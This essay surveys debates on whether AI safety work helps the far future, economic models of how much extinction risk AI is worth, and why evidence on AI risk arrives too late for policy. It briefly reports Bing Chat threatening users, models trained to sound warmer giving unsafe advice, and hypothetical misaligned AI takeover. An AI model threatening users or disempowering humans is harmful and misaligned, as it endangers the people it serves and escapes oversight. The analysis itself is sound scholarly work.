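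The empirical premise is that people's picture of the consequences is that coarse for any two actions. It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. Mogensen had questioned some rankings of actions, and DiGiovanni questions all of them. His conclusion doesn't affect other reasons for acting, such as honesty, compassion and love for particular people.

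The argument depends mostly on its empirical premise. DiGiovanni (2025) defends this premise in the third post of his series, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, with two considerations. One is that the possibilities people have thought of may be a biased sample. He imagines someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds and then learns that the campaign could help a hostile AI take over by winning it sympathy. How much more pessimistic the campaigner should become about the possibilities nobody has thought of depends on how readily people notice reasons for a project compared with reasons against it. Someone eager to act may notice more of the reasons in favour, while a cautious person may notice more of the reasons against.

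Familiar possibilities are also vague. "A misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves one percent of the reachable universe to humans. Analysts can divide such a category by asking yes-or-no questions, but each question doubles the number of cases. Twenty questions give more than a million cases, and DiGiovanni thinks each case would still be too vague for anyone to weigh its good against its bad.

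### One safety programme, two signs

DiGiovanni tests the argument on AI control, which is research on how to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they have bad goals. He assumes that the far future will settle into one of four states, and that the work matters only by changing how likely each one is. The total effect is

$$\Delta V = \sum_i \Delta p_i \, v_i$$

where Δ*p* is the change in a state's probability and *v* is its value. The changes have to add up to zero. The table gives his ranges, with the changes in percentage points.

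| Who shapes the far future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue: AIs that have disempowered humans | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent: humans with relatively kind values | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent: humans with relatively cruel values | Whatever remains | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other: everything else, including nobody from Earth | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The research could make an AI takeover more likely if it speeds up AI development or makes companies complacent. It could also add to an arms race that ends in a war with new weapons. Alien civilisations might then settle the space that humans would have used, and might use it better or worse than humans would.

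DiGiovanni picks numbers from these ranges and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption that changes | Research is good | Research is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a benevolent human future | 2.0, total +0.0058 | 0.2, total −0.0122 |
| Effect on the chance of a rogue AI future | −0.5 points, total +0.0005 | +0.5 points, total −0.0045 |
| Share of the avoided rogue AI futures that become benevolent | All, total +0.0010 | One fifth, total −0.0003 |

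The first total comes from a two-point fall in the chance of a rogue AI future worth 0.7. The benevolent state gains one point, the malevolent state a tenth of a point and the "other" state the rest:

$$-0.02(0.7) + 0.01(2.0) + 0.001(-0.2) + 0.009(0) = +0.0058$$

The total reaches zero when a benevolent human future is worth 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue AI future. So the research can do harm even if it prevents takeovers and a benevolent human future is better than a rogue AI one. This is because only half of the prevented takeovers lead to benevolent human futures, and nearly all the rest lead to the "other" state, which has no value in this case. In the last row, the research does good only if more than about three-eighths of the prevented takeovers lead to benevolent human futures.

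The harm is less obvious in the second row, where the rogue AI future is worth zero. Making that future more likely is harmful only because it displaces "other" futures, which are worth 0.5.

DiGiovanni writes that he pulled these numbers out of thin air, and that this is the point, because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. The calculation therefore shows what someone who wants a definite answer has to rule out, but it can't show that his ranges are right. Averaging the six totals doesn't give a definite answer either, because their mean is −0.0016 but six other draws from the same ranges could have a positive mean.

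Research could narrow some of these ranges more than others. Whether control research makes companies complacent depends on how companies behave, much as whether a slowdown reduces risk depends on how rivals behave. DiGiovanni calls an intervention implementation-robust if it moves its target in the intended direction without doing larger harm elsewhere, and researchers can collect some evidence about that. He calls it outcome-robust if moving the target is itself good, which depends on whether a future run by humans is better than one run by AIs. No experiment on current models provides direct evidence about that. Even someone with a complete theory of value would have to predict what each civilisation would do.

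### A missing theory or an unreachable one

In July 2026 DiGiovanni answered readers' questions on the Effective Altruism Forum (Tremlett and DiGiovanni 2026, *AMA*). Ben West, one of the critics, asked him what kind of ignorance the argument rests on. Researchers may not have developed the right theory yet. They may be able to develop one but never validate it, because nobody observes the value of the far future, and a theory that forecasts the next few years well might not forecast the far future well. Or even a validated theory might not help, because the decisive considerations lie outside anything a theory could include.

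DiGiovanni answered that the problem was mostly a missing theory, though he was open to the other two explanations. He thinks that some attainable amount of information, combined with good enough modelling, would let people compare actions on impartial grounds without observing the far future. But he considers the bar very high. Even if AI made forecasts several years ahead much more accurate, he would see no reason to expect enough accuracy about the far future to settle which actions are better. A theory built from concepts rather than forecasts would have to cover a "ludicrously complex" web of factors. West had suggested a theory of movements that try to shape new technologies, as good as twentieth-century economics. DiGiovanni suspected that people would still be clueless even with such a theory.

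In his 2025 series, DiGiovanni wrote of "irreducible indeterminacy", meaning that more thought about the present evidence would not produce a single correct number. New evidence still could, so on his account the uncertainty is epistemic and can in principle be reduced. By contrast, the evidence about what happened to the crew of the *Mary Celeste* is probably gone.

This uncertainty counts as irreducible, however, if no *feasible* research could guide the choice, and by that standard it probably is irreducible for anyone who has to decide in the next few years. DiGiovanni thinks very advanced AI might or might not get around the problem. If it does, the answer will come from the kind of system whose dangers prompted the question, too late to inform decisions about whether and how to build it.

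The forecast that no feasible study would help could still be wrong. When a reader asked whether cluelessness was increasing or decreasing, DiGiovanni guessed that it was decreasing slightly. His main reason was that people watching AI progress can reason better than earlier generations about what will govern the far future.

### Why not make a best guess?

Many critics conclude that because people have to choose anyway, they should act on their best guess. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares imagines someone forced at gunpoint to bet on one particular minute. The bet requires far more precision than anyone has, but the player should still pick the minute as well as possible. DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose does not supply an impartial reason for either option. Both can be right. A player who thinks some minutes are likelier than others can use that belief, but if evidence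 about the far future points both ways and there is no rule for weighing it, a best guess depends on the arbitrary choices of the person making it.

Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, treat unawareness as ordinary uncertainty. They argue that everyone reasons with simplified models, and that the gaps in a model are one more kind of missing information. They also doubt that a reasonable set of probabilities would contain even one on which work against AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100 (one life per $100,000). DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how badly such work can backfire. The disagreement is about whether the lowest reasonable estimate is below zero, meaning net harm. DiGiovanni's invented numbers don't establish that it is, and Greaves and MacAskill would need an argument for excluding every scenario in which the work does harm.

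MacAskill and Soares also argue that if nobody knows whether an action's unknown consequences favour it, one should expect them to cancel out, like the consequences of helping the stranger. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction is different from knowing that the two sides are exactly equal, and that each newly discovered consideration should change one's view of those still undiscovered, so the two sides no longer balance. Another forum user replies that anyone who knows which way their estimates are biased can correct them. DiGiovanni responds that the evidence suggests bias in several directions at once.

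Someone posting on behalf of Anthropic's model Claude pressed this point in the July session with an example from the philosopher James Joyce. An urn contains coins with one grey side and one black side, and for every coin that favours grey, another favours black by the same amount. If you draw a coin and toss it, you know nothing about its bias, but the chance of grey is exactly one half because the possibilities are symmetric. The poster asked why unknown consequences shouldn't be treated the same way. DiGiovanni seemed to accept one half for the urn, but said that people can have general reasons to doubt the symmetry of unknown consequences, such as the biased sampling of ideas, without knowing what any of those consequences are. The follow-up question was whether those general reasons could justify only a limited amount of imprecision. This matters because if the effect of biased sampling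 is limited, a large enough known benefit would outweigh it. The published session contains no answer.

Gregory Lewis argues that people make better decisions when they commit to precise probabilities, and that a better-than-chance record on hard geopolitical forecasts is some reason to trust similar guesses about which actions are good. If a hunch about the sign of an action is right 51 percent of the time, and the stakes are equal either way, following it is better than tossing a coin. But if its reliability could be anywhere from 45 to 60 percent, the maximality rule doesn't favor either choice. The evidence for Lewis's view comes from questions that resolved within a few years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, results on such questions could not establish whether superforecasters or experts were more reliable about extinction by 2100, and the far future is much harder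 to forecast. DiGiovanni adds that "better decisions" already assumes a precise probability distribution over the decisions people face. This reply is weaker, because someone can keep a record of decisions and their results without first settling how to assign probabilities to the far future.

Johan Gustafsson's money-pump argument is an objection to incomparability. Suppose you have a concert ticket and £1, and you consider the concert ticket incomparable with a play ticket, with or without the £1. You may swap the concert ticket and the £1 for the play ticket, and later swap the play ticket for the concert ticket alone. Each swap is permissible, but you have lost £1. DiGiovanni answers that this is a problem only if each choice must ignore earlier choices, a principle he finds less plausible than his normative premise. A person who remembers giving up the £1 can refuse the second swap.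 The money pump is therefore a reason to plan ahead, but it is not evidence about which action is better for the far future.

Critics including Mogensen, who wrote *Maximal Cluelessness*, also object that some actions are obviously better than others, so any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni replies that nobody perceives total consequences directly. Believing that one action has better consequences depends on beliefs about what those consequences are, and they are too complex for an intuition about the total to be trustworthy. This reply is persuasive against intuitions about the year one million. It is less persuasive against the narrower intuition that preventing billions of deaths is good, but DiGiovanni can accept that intuition on other moral grounds.

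### Do ordinary decisions have the same problem?

The researcher Richard Ngo objects that people face unawareness in everyday decisions too. Someone who founds a company or moves to another country cannot model the consequences precisely and will miss some of them. Ngo asks why an altruist should be clueless if that person isn't.

DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree. He trusts intuition when people both understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases, and he thinks altruists who care about the whole future have neither. An action becomes incomparable with its alternatives when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Someone choosing a present for an old friend could fill in the details in many ways and still make the same choice.

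This answer is principled, but it weakens the argument. If the difference is one of degree, some impartial comparisons could be manageable. Those involving effects that tend to reinforce themselves are natural candidates. People who learn to read can more easily learn other things and correct their mistakes. People also generally try to stop disasters that would hurt them, whereas nobody tries to stop good effects just because they are good. Anyone relying on this would have to show that such effects last and stay good, and literacy also helps people build weapons.

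It is harder to say whether AI safety is manageable. People have sometimes made new technologies safer, but they have never steered a civilisation for a million years.

### Have good causes turned out to be bad?

If altruists have often discovered that a cause they supported did harm, they should expect this to happen again. DiGiovanni uses this argument to support the claim that current judgments are fragile. West disputes it, and asked for the clearest case in which people were confident that something was good, learned of a new consideration, and became confident that it was bad.

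DiGiovanni gave the example of persuading people to eat less beef. They may eat chicken instead, and it takes many more chickens than cattle to provide the same amount of meat. He guessed that many people who care about animals thought eating less beef was clearly good until they thought of this, and clearly bad afterwards. West replied that he had heard the idea at one of his first effective altruism conferences, and thought he knew it from a 2007 post. He said he may have misjudged its importance but was never unaware of it.

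They also disagreed about early efforts to warn the public about advanced AI. DiGiovanni thinks the people giving the warnings considered them good on balance, though drawing attention to a powerful technology can also attract people who want to build it. West pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named this danger, the "attention hazard", in 2011, and remembered someone telling him in 2015 that a leading AI safety organisation was doing harm for this reason. West's impression is that effective altruists have made their discussions more precise since 2016 but have found few entirely new considerations.

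DiGiovanni replied that people in these cases knew of the risks only in outline, and gave them too little weight because they had not worked out how the harm would happen. That fits his definition of unawareness, but almost any badly underestimated risk would fit it too, so the historical evidence is worse at distinguishing unawareness from ordinary miscalibration. West's examples therefore weaken the case for completely unforeseen reversals, but not the case for vague understanding of risks.

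Another participant in the session thought that a movement as young as effective altruism was the wrong place to look, and gave the example of alchemists who discovered gunpowder while looking for a way to live forever. They could hardly have imagined modern warfare. Greaves and MacAskill similarly suggest that well-meaning people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity by force, and would not have thought of promoting science. West finds such examples less compelling than they seem, partly because studies of how long historical events keep their influence generally find weaker effects than people imagine.

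Historians could study this more systematically by collecting projects whose founders wrote down what they expected, then counting how often a consideration missing from the plans reversed the verdict on the project. DiGiovanni proposes a related study, which would test forecasting methods in fields where such considerations have been discovered more or less often. Either study could strengthen or weaken his argument, but neither would show whether AI safety work is good, and both could count only the reversals that somebody has noticed.

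### The 2026 essay competition

In the summer of 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. According to its call for papers, *CFP*, the grant-maker Macroscopic Ventures paid for the prizes. *Results*, by Aldred and Tremlett (2026), reports that 76 essays arrived. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, whom DiGiovanni credits with key points in his argument. They awarded three prizes but withheld another of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. All three judges had a stake in the argument, so their verdict is weak evidence that it is sound.

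Elliott Thornley won first prize for an argument that accepts imprecise probabilities and uses them against DiGiovanni's conclusion. The invented numbers below give the expected value of some options under two probability assignments.

| Option | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Work at a careful AI company | 10 | 0 |
| Campaign for a pause | 0 | 10 |
| Do a little of both | 4 | 4 |
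| Toss a coin between the company and the campaign | 5 | 5 |

None of the first three options beats another under both assignments, so the maximality rule does not rank them. But under each assignment, the coin toss beats doing a little of both. Someone who accepts the rule can therefore justify at least one preference, for the coin toss over doing a little of both.

Clifton called this a really neat argument, but he doubts that people can identify such options in practice or that they must prefer the coin toss. He also thinks that being best under one assignment is very weak support for an option, because the same option could be terrible under another. If people can find real cases with this structure, Thornley's argument seems to refute the claim that no impartial preference is ever justified. It does not show whether to work for the company or campaign for the pause, which is the choice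 that many people worried about AI face.

Magnus Vinding criticizes the maximality rule because a single dissenting probability assignment can change its result. The rule gives no ranking between doing nothing and an action worth between −1 and +99, and the same is true for an action worth between −10 and +14. He suggests measuring how strongly the evidence favours an action, for example by dividing the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Compared with doing nothing, the first action scores 49/50 = 0.98 and the second 2/12 = 0.17.

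Clifton objects that nobody knows where the ranges end. If the second action could be as bad as −16 instead of −10, its midpoint falls to −1 and its score to −0.07, so doing nothing scores better. For AI safety, the ends of the range are the least certain part, so Vinding's measure would not settle whether its effect is good or bad. The measure is more useful where most of the range lies on one side of zero and moving the ends would not change the answer.

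The other second-prize essay proposes bracketing, which means setting aside the consequences a decision-maker is clueless about. Bracketing makes decisions possible by changing which effects count, but it leaves open whether an action is good for the far future.

### Who needs an answer?

Governments mostly don't need to answer this question, because the risk to people living this century is already a strong reason to act. Even the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study saw a 1 percent chance of AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity, which implies an expected loss of about 48 million lives.

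The question matters more to funders who justify AI safety by its effect on trillions of future beings and could spend the money on mosquito nets or farm animal welfare instead. They have funded safety work for years without an answer, and Toby Crisford suggests in *A case for ignoring unawareness* that they may as well carry on. If DiGiovanni is right, no choice is better than another on impartial grounds, so they lose nothing by acting as though he is wrong. Crisford grants that DiGiovanni can convincingly reply that people also have other reasons for acting. If there is no impartial reason to prefer one option, compassion for people who are ill today may be a reason to buy the nets, and a funder who ignored DiGiovanni's argument would then be making a mistake.

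How a funder rejects the argument also affects where the money should go. DiGiovanni thinks someone who sets aside the consequences they are clueless about should probably favour causes with near-term benefits. Someone who trusts best guesses about the whole future has to include strange possibilities, such as alien civilisations, in those guesses before concluding that preventing a takeover is good.

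## How much risk is worth taking?

Even if research settled every factual question about AI, governments and companies would still have to decide how much danger to accept in return for its benefits. Two officials could agree that a new system has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise make people richer and longer-lived, yet disagree about whether to approve it. Economists have modelled which assumptions such a choice depends on, and several of those assumptions are value judgements.

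### The price of faster growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper by an economist at Stanford that became a journal article in 2024, studied how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In his first model, the AI raises consumption per person by a fraction *g* each year and has a probability *δ* each year of ending humanity. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

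$$\delta \, v(c) < g$$

*c* is consumption relative to today's, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. By standard American estimates, a year of life is worth about $250,000, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is now about 6. Suppose *g* is 10 percent and *δ* is 1 percent. One more year of AI then raises consumption by 10 percent, with an expected loss equal to 6 percent of consumption, so society should go ahead. If *δ* is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent, and society should stop at once.

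As people get richer, their lives become more valuable to them, and the expected loss eventually catches up with the gain. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, here called *θ*. Jones sets the value of being dead at zero. The value of a year of life, *u*, is then

$$u(c) = 6 + \ln c \;\; (\theta = 1), \qquad u(c) = 7 - \frac{1}{c} \;\; (\theta = 2)$$

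If *θ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of a year, without limit. If *θ* is 2, no amount of consumption can raise that value above 7, compared with 6 today.

With *δ* at 1 percent, society should stop when *v* reaches 10. If *θ* is 1, that takes 40 years, during which people become 55 times richer and run a 33 percent risk of extinction. If *θ* is 2, it takes four and a half years, during which people become 57 percent richer and run a 4 percent risk. The growth rate and the yearly risk of extinction are the same in both cases.

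Jones's second model has a single gamble, in which everyone dies with some probability as soon as society adopts the AI. Let *U*(*g*, *m*) be the value of the future when consumption grows at rate *g* and people die at rate *m* a year. The highest acceptable risk is

$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{U(g_0, m_0)}{U(g_{AI}, m_{AI})}$$

where the subscript 0 marks the world without AI. If *θ* is 2 and *ρ* is the rate at which later years count for less,

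$$U(g,m) = \frac{7}{\rho + m} - \frac{1}{\rho + m + g}$$

Jones assumes growth of 2 percent without AI and 10 percent with it, and sets both *ρ* (after allowing for births) and the death rate *m* at 1 percent. On these assumptions, the future is worth 325 years of today's consumption without AI and about 342 with it, so society should accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the future with AI is worth 458 years of today's consumption and the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent.

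| *θ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *θ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer life justifies a much larger one, because the limit on the value of extra consumption does not apply to extra years of life.

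Jones made up the yearly risks in his first model and does not claim to settle whether society should shut AI down. He also leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has lowered the risk. Tom Houlden added this option in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in his code and found that a pause was best in some cases.

### A gamble for people now alive

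In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should wait before launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without superintelligence.

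People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of universal death is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If AI adds only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent.

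The gap between Bostrom's 97 percent and Jones's 29 percent comes mostly from assumptions about medicine. With Bostrom's lifespans, Jones's formula gives the same 97 percent if there is no discounting, and 72 percent at Jones's 1 percent discount rate. Biologists could narrow this part of the disagreement by finding out how far anyone can slow ageing.

Waiting changes the advice. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the danger at a steady rate *r*, while people keep dying at rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after it. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

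$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, *p*\* is about 19 percent. People should then wait eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also reports the delays for people who care less about later years. With a 3 percent discount rate, the eight-month wait grows to 2.6 years, because the centuries of extra life lose much of their value.

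In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom argues that older people generally gain from an earlier launch, so part of this dispute may be about how large the risk is rather than whose interests count.

### Counting people who are not yet born

Bostrom leaves the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might exist later, for future work, but his timing model can show how much the choice of view matters. Suppose something other than AI has a 0.1 percent chance each year of ending humanity, and a successful launch removes that danger and opens a very long future. On the impersonal view, the only downside of waiting is that 0.1 percent annual risk, because new people replace those who die. The best time to launch is then when the AI risk has fallen to 0.001/(0.001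 + *r*), or about 0.9 percent. From a starting risk of 20 percent, that takes 29 years instead of eight months.

Jones's second model covers the cases between these extremes. The table below gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction from adopting AI. It assumes that *θ* is 2, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent, and 1 percent of people die each year, or 0.5 percent if AI improves medicine. The 0.1 percent yearly chance that something else ends humanity replaces Jones's discount rate and continues after the launch. Births match deaths, so the population stays constant.

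| Weight on people not yet born | AI raises growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 48% |
| One tenth | 2.0% | 29% |
| One half | 0.8% | 7% |
| Full | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If AI halves the death rate and has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, someone who gives future people no weight or a tenth of full weight should go ahead, while someone who gives them half or full weight should refuse. For someone who gives them full weight, longer lives add no value because, in a population of constant size, they mean fewer births.

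That result depends on the birth rate. In one of Jones's examples, the number of births stays the same while lives become twice as long, so the population eventually doubles. Someone who counted everyone equally would then accept a risk of up to 50 percent. Whether births would fall is a question for demographers, but the answer affects the choice only for people who give the unborn some weight.

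### Questions of value and mixed questions

No observation could show that the right weight for possible people is one half, so choosing a weight is purely a question of value.

Another is how to weigh suffering against flourishing. Suppose everyone agrees that a surviving civilisation would have 99 happy lives for every miserable one. If misery counts as much as happiness, each hundred lives add 98 to the total. If misery counts a hundred times as much, they subtract 1, so preventing extinction makes the total worse.

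Whether some people may impose risk on others is also a question of value. In Jones's first model with *θ* at 2, the best choice for a person depends on how much they consume. If AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate, someone who consumes half the American average should want it to run for about 11 years, at an 11 percent risk of extinction. Someone who consumes twice the average should want it never to start. Economists can calculate these figures, but they cannot say whether a company in a rich country may risk the lives of people elsewhere who never agreed to it, even if many of them would gain.

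Some philosophers give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain. He also considers the view that living far beyond 70 adds little to a life that is already full. This would instead favour waiting, since the young would risk losing decades and the old would have little to gain.

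Evidence can partly answer other questions. Bostrom rejects the "full life" view partly because the value people place on old age may reflect illness and loneliness rather than age itself. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is evidence against the claim that very old people place little value on more life, but it does not show how much priority they should have over the young.

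The value of *θ* is also only partly an empirical question. Economists can estimate it from the risks people take with their incomes. Using that estimate to decide how much extinction risk a government may accept requires a further judgment, because people who risk their own income are not risking other people's lives.

Whether an AI system has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake, is partly a scientific question. Researchers can study whether a system has stable preferences, whether its reports of feelings match what happens inside it, and whether it would make the same reports if its training data contained no human descriptions of feelings. These findings could change our estimate of how likely the system is to have experiences, but they would not show whether a system with preferences and no experiences deserves consideration. Whether AIs have moral status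 affects how bad an AI takeover would be, since a future populated by AIs whose lives matter is worth more than one in which nothing has value.

### What research can still do

Researchers can find out which value judgement a choice depends on. In the table's second column, going ahead is the better choice under all four weights if the risk is below 0.5 percent, and refusing is better under all four if it is above 48 percent. Between those figures, the choice can depend on the weight given to future people. A study that lowered the estimated risk from 20 to 0.3 percent would therefore end the disagreement about what to do without anyone changing their values, while one that lowered it only to 10 percent would leave most of the disagreement in place.

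Researchers can also look for options that do well on several views. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that people will build AI anyway and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual output per person. Jones also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output during Covid-19, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

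In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction at the end of a decade, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output each year if future generations count for nothing, and 29.5 percent if one future generation counts. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent with no weight on future generations and 18.4 percent with one generation counted.

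People who disagree about how much future generations matter can therefore agree to spend more on safety, provided that the spending works. In a third of the simulations that gave no weight to future generations, the best amount to spend was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Evidence about the size of the risk and how much spending reduces it may affect decisions about the first few billion dollars more than any argument about future generations.

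The ability to pause just before launch is another such option. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). People who count future generations would wait longer and might not want to hurry, but they would also want to be able to test the system and stop. Bostrom stresses that his models do not by themselves support any policy, because a badly designed pause could do harm.

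Medical research could also make the two views easier to reconcile. Bostrom considers a case in which people are confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then harm existing people less than waiting ten years does now. Those who care only about people now alive would have less reason to hurry, so those who care about the whole future would get more of the delay they want.

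### Acting while unsure about ethics

A decision-maker who cannot tell which moral view is right can weight each view by its probability of being right, as with other uncertainty. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that future people count fully and a 50 percent chance that they do not count at all. If a year of a living person's life is worth the same on both views, this is the same as giving future people half weight. If AI halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk is then 7 percent.

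This method gives a definite answer, but the view with the largest stakes can dominate it. The table uses a 0.1 percent chance each year that something else ends humanity, which gives an average future of about 1,000 years. If that chance were 0.001 percent, the average future would be 100,000 years. An official who gives only a 10 percent probability to the view that future people count fully would then accept a risk of less than 1 percent, instead of 29 percent. Critics can reasonably object that a view the official thinks is probably wrong should not determine the answer.

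A moral parliament is meant to avoid this. Each view gets a number of imaginary delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests that the person-affecting view could be one caucus in such a parliament. Its delegates might accept a longer delay in exchange for a large research programme on ageing. But someone has to set the bargaining rules and decide what happens if the delegates fail to agree. If the default is to launch, the delegates who want to wait have little bargaining power.

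Surveys can show officials what the public prefers, which they may otherwise misjudge. In the hospital study, people deciding on behalf of patients systematically underestimated how unwilling the patients were to trade away time. Surveys could also test whether people are more averse to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies than to the certain death of one person in ten. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, and Jones's models treat them as equivalent, but he notes that many people feel they are different. Even a clear majority would not show which risk is right to take, since the people who would be born later cannot answer the survey.

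### Can philosophers settle it?

People who think moral philosophy makes progress can point to arguments that give others reason to change their minds. In an example from Bostrom, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. If people who have already lived longer have a weaker claim to more years, the 10-year-old should get it. Bostrom finds this implausible, because both would otherwise have the same total lifespan. Anyone who holds that principle but shares his reaction has a reason to give it up. Philosophers can also show that two popular principles contradict each other, so that anyone who holds both has to choose between them.

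Those who expect disagreement to last can reply that such arguments only show people what they are committed to. Someone who thinks the 10-year-old has a stronger claim has made no logical mistake, and no experiment could prove them wrong. If philosophers did converge, it might be because they had similar educations or because dissenters had left the field.

A funder who expects progress on population ethics and the moral status of AI should pay for that research well before anyone has to decide on a launch. If disagreement will last, the money may do more good spent on institutions in which people with different values can agree on a limit, such as a maximum risk that no company may exceed without public consent.

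## Answers that arrive before the decision and answers that arrive after it

The table pairs each of the eight questions with one decision that depends on it and shows whether the answer came before that decision's deadline. A question's entry could change if it were paired with another decision.

| Question | Decision that needed the answer | When the answer came |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are AI capabilities growing? | Whether a law should fix a capability threshold | Before, for software tasks |
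| When will AI match humans across most work? | Whether to fund research that takes eight years | Not yet, and perhaps only when it happens |
| Will progress be gradual or sudden? | How much to prepare before AI does most AI research | Not yet, though company experiments could give part of it |
| Does AI help untrained people make biological weapons? | Whether to add safeguards to the models of 2025 | After, by about nine months |
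| Can near-term evidence settle how likely a catastrophe is? | Which safety rules to adopt in the next few years | Not yet; most of the test questions run to 2030 |
| Would slowing AI development make things better or worse? | Whether to delay training in 2026 | Before, on how far rivals lag; after, on what rivals did |
| Is reducing the risk good for the far future? | Whether to fund AI safety or nearer causes | Not yet, and perhaps never |
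| How much risk is worth taking? | Whether to launch a useful but dangerous system | Research can inform the choice but cannot make it |

Only the first question had a clear answer in time, partly because each new model adds one measurement to an existing trend. The weapons question is just as easy to define, but each new answer requires another group of volunteers and a few more months in a laboratory.

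### Why answers come late

The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. Studies also take time, as the laboratory trial of novices did.

Meanwhile, the models change. In February, Bengio and colleagues released an assessment based on evidence published before December 2025. It reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In May, METR added a model with an 80 percent horizon of just over three hours. If "reliably" means about 80 percent of the time, the assessment's figure was too low by a factor of about six within three months. Rules can also become outdated, because some apply only to models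 trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

Sometimes only a company has the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, threatened some of its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, complain that Microsoft patched the problem and never published a report on it. Outsiders can't easily repeat a company's work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

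Other evidence appears only when people use a system. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored similarly on standard tests.

Even years of use may reveal little about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would complete nine in a row 39 percent of the time, and one with a one-in-a-hundred chance would do so 91 percent of the time. Nine successes are therefore weak evidence that the risk is one in a hundred rather than one in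 ten.

### Acting too early or too late

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. A government that acts on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or harmful rules that are hard to remove, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend a particular policy. Which mistake is worse depends on the risk. An unnecessary reporting rule creates some paperwork, but a missing safeguard on a model that helps terrorists could lead to many deaths.

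David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes an older version of this problem. While a technology is new, people can change its course, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. On this account, a correct answer can be nearly useless if it comes late, even if nothing went wrong in the meantime.

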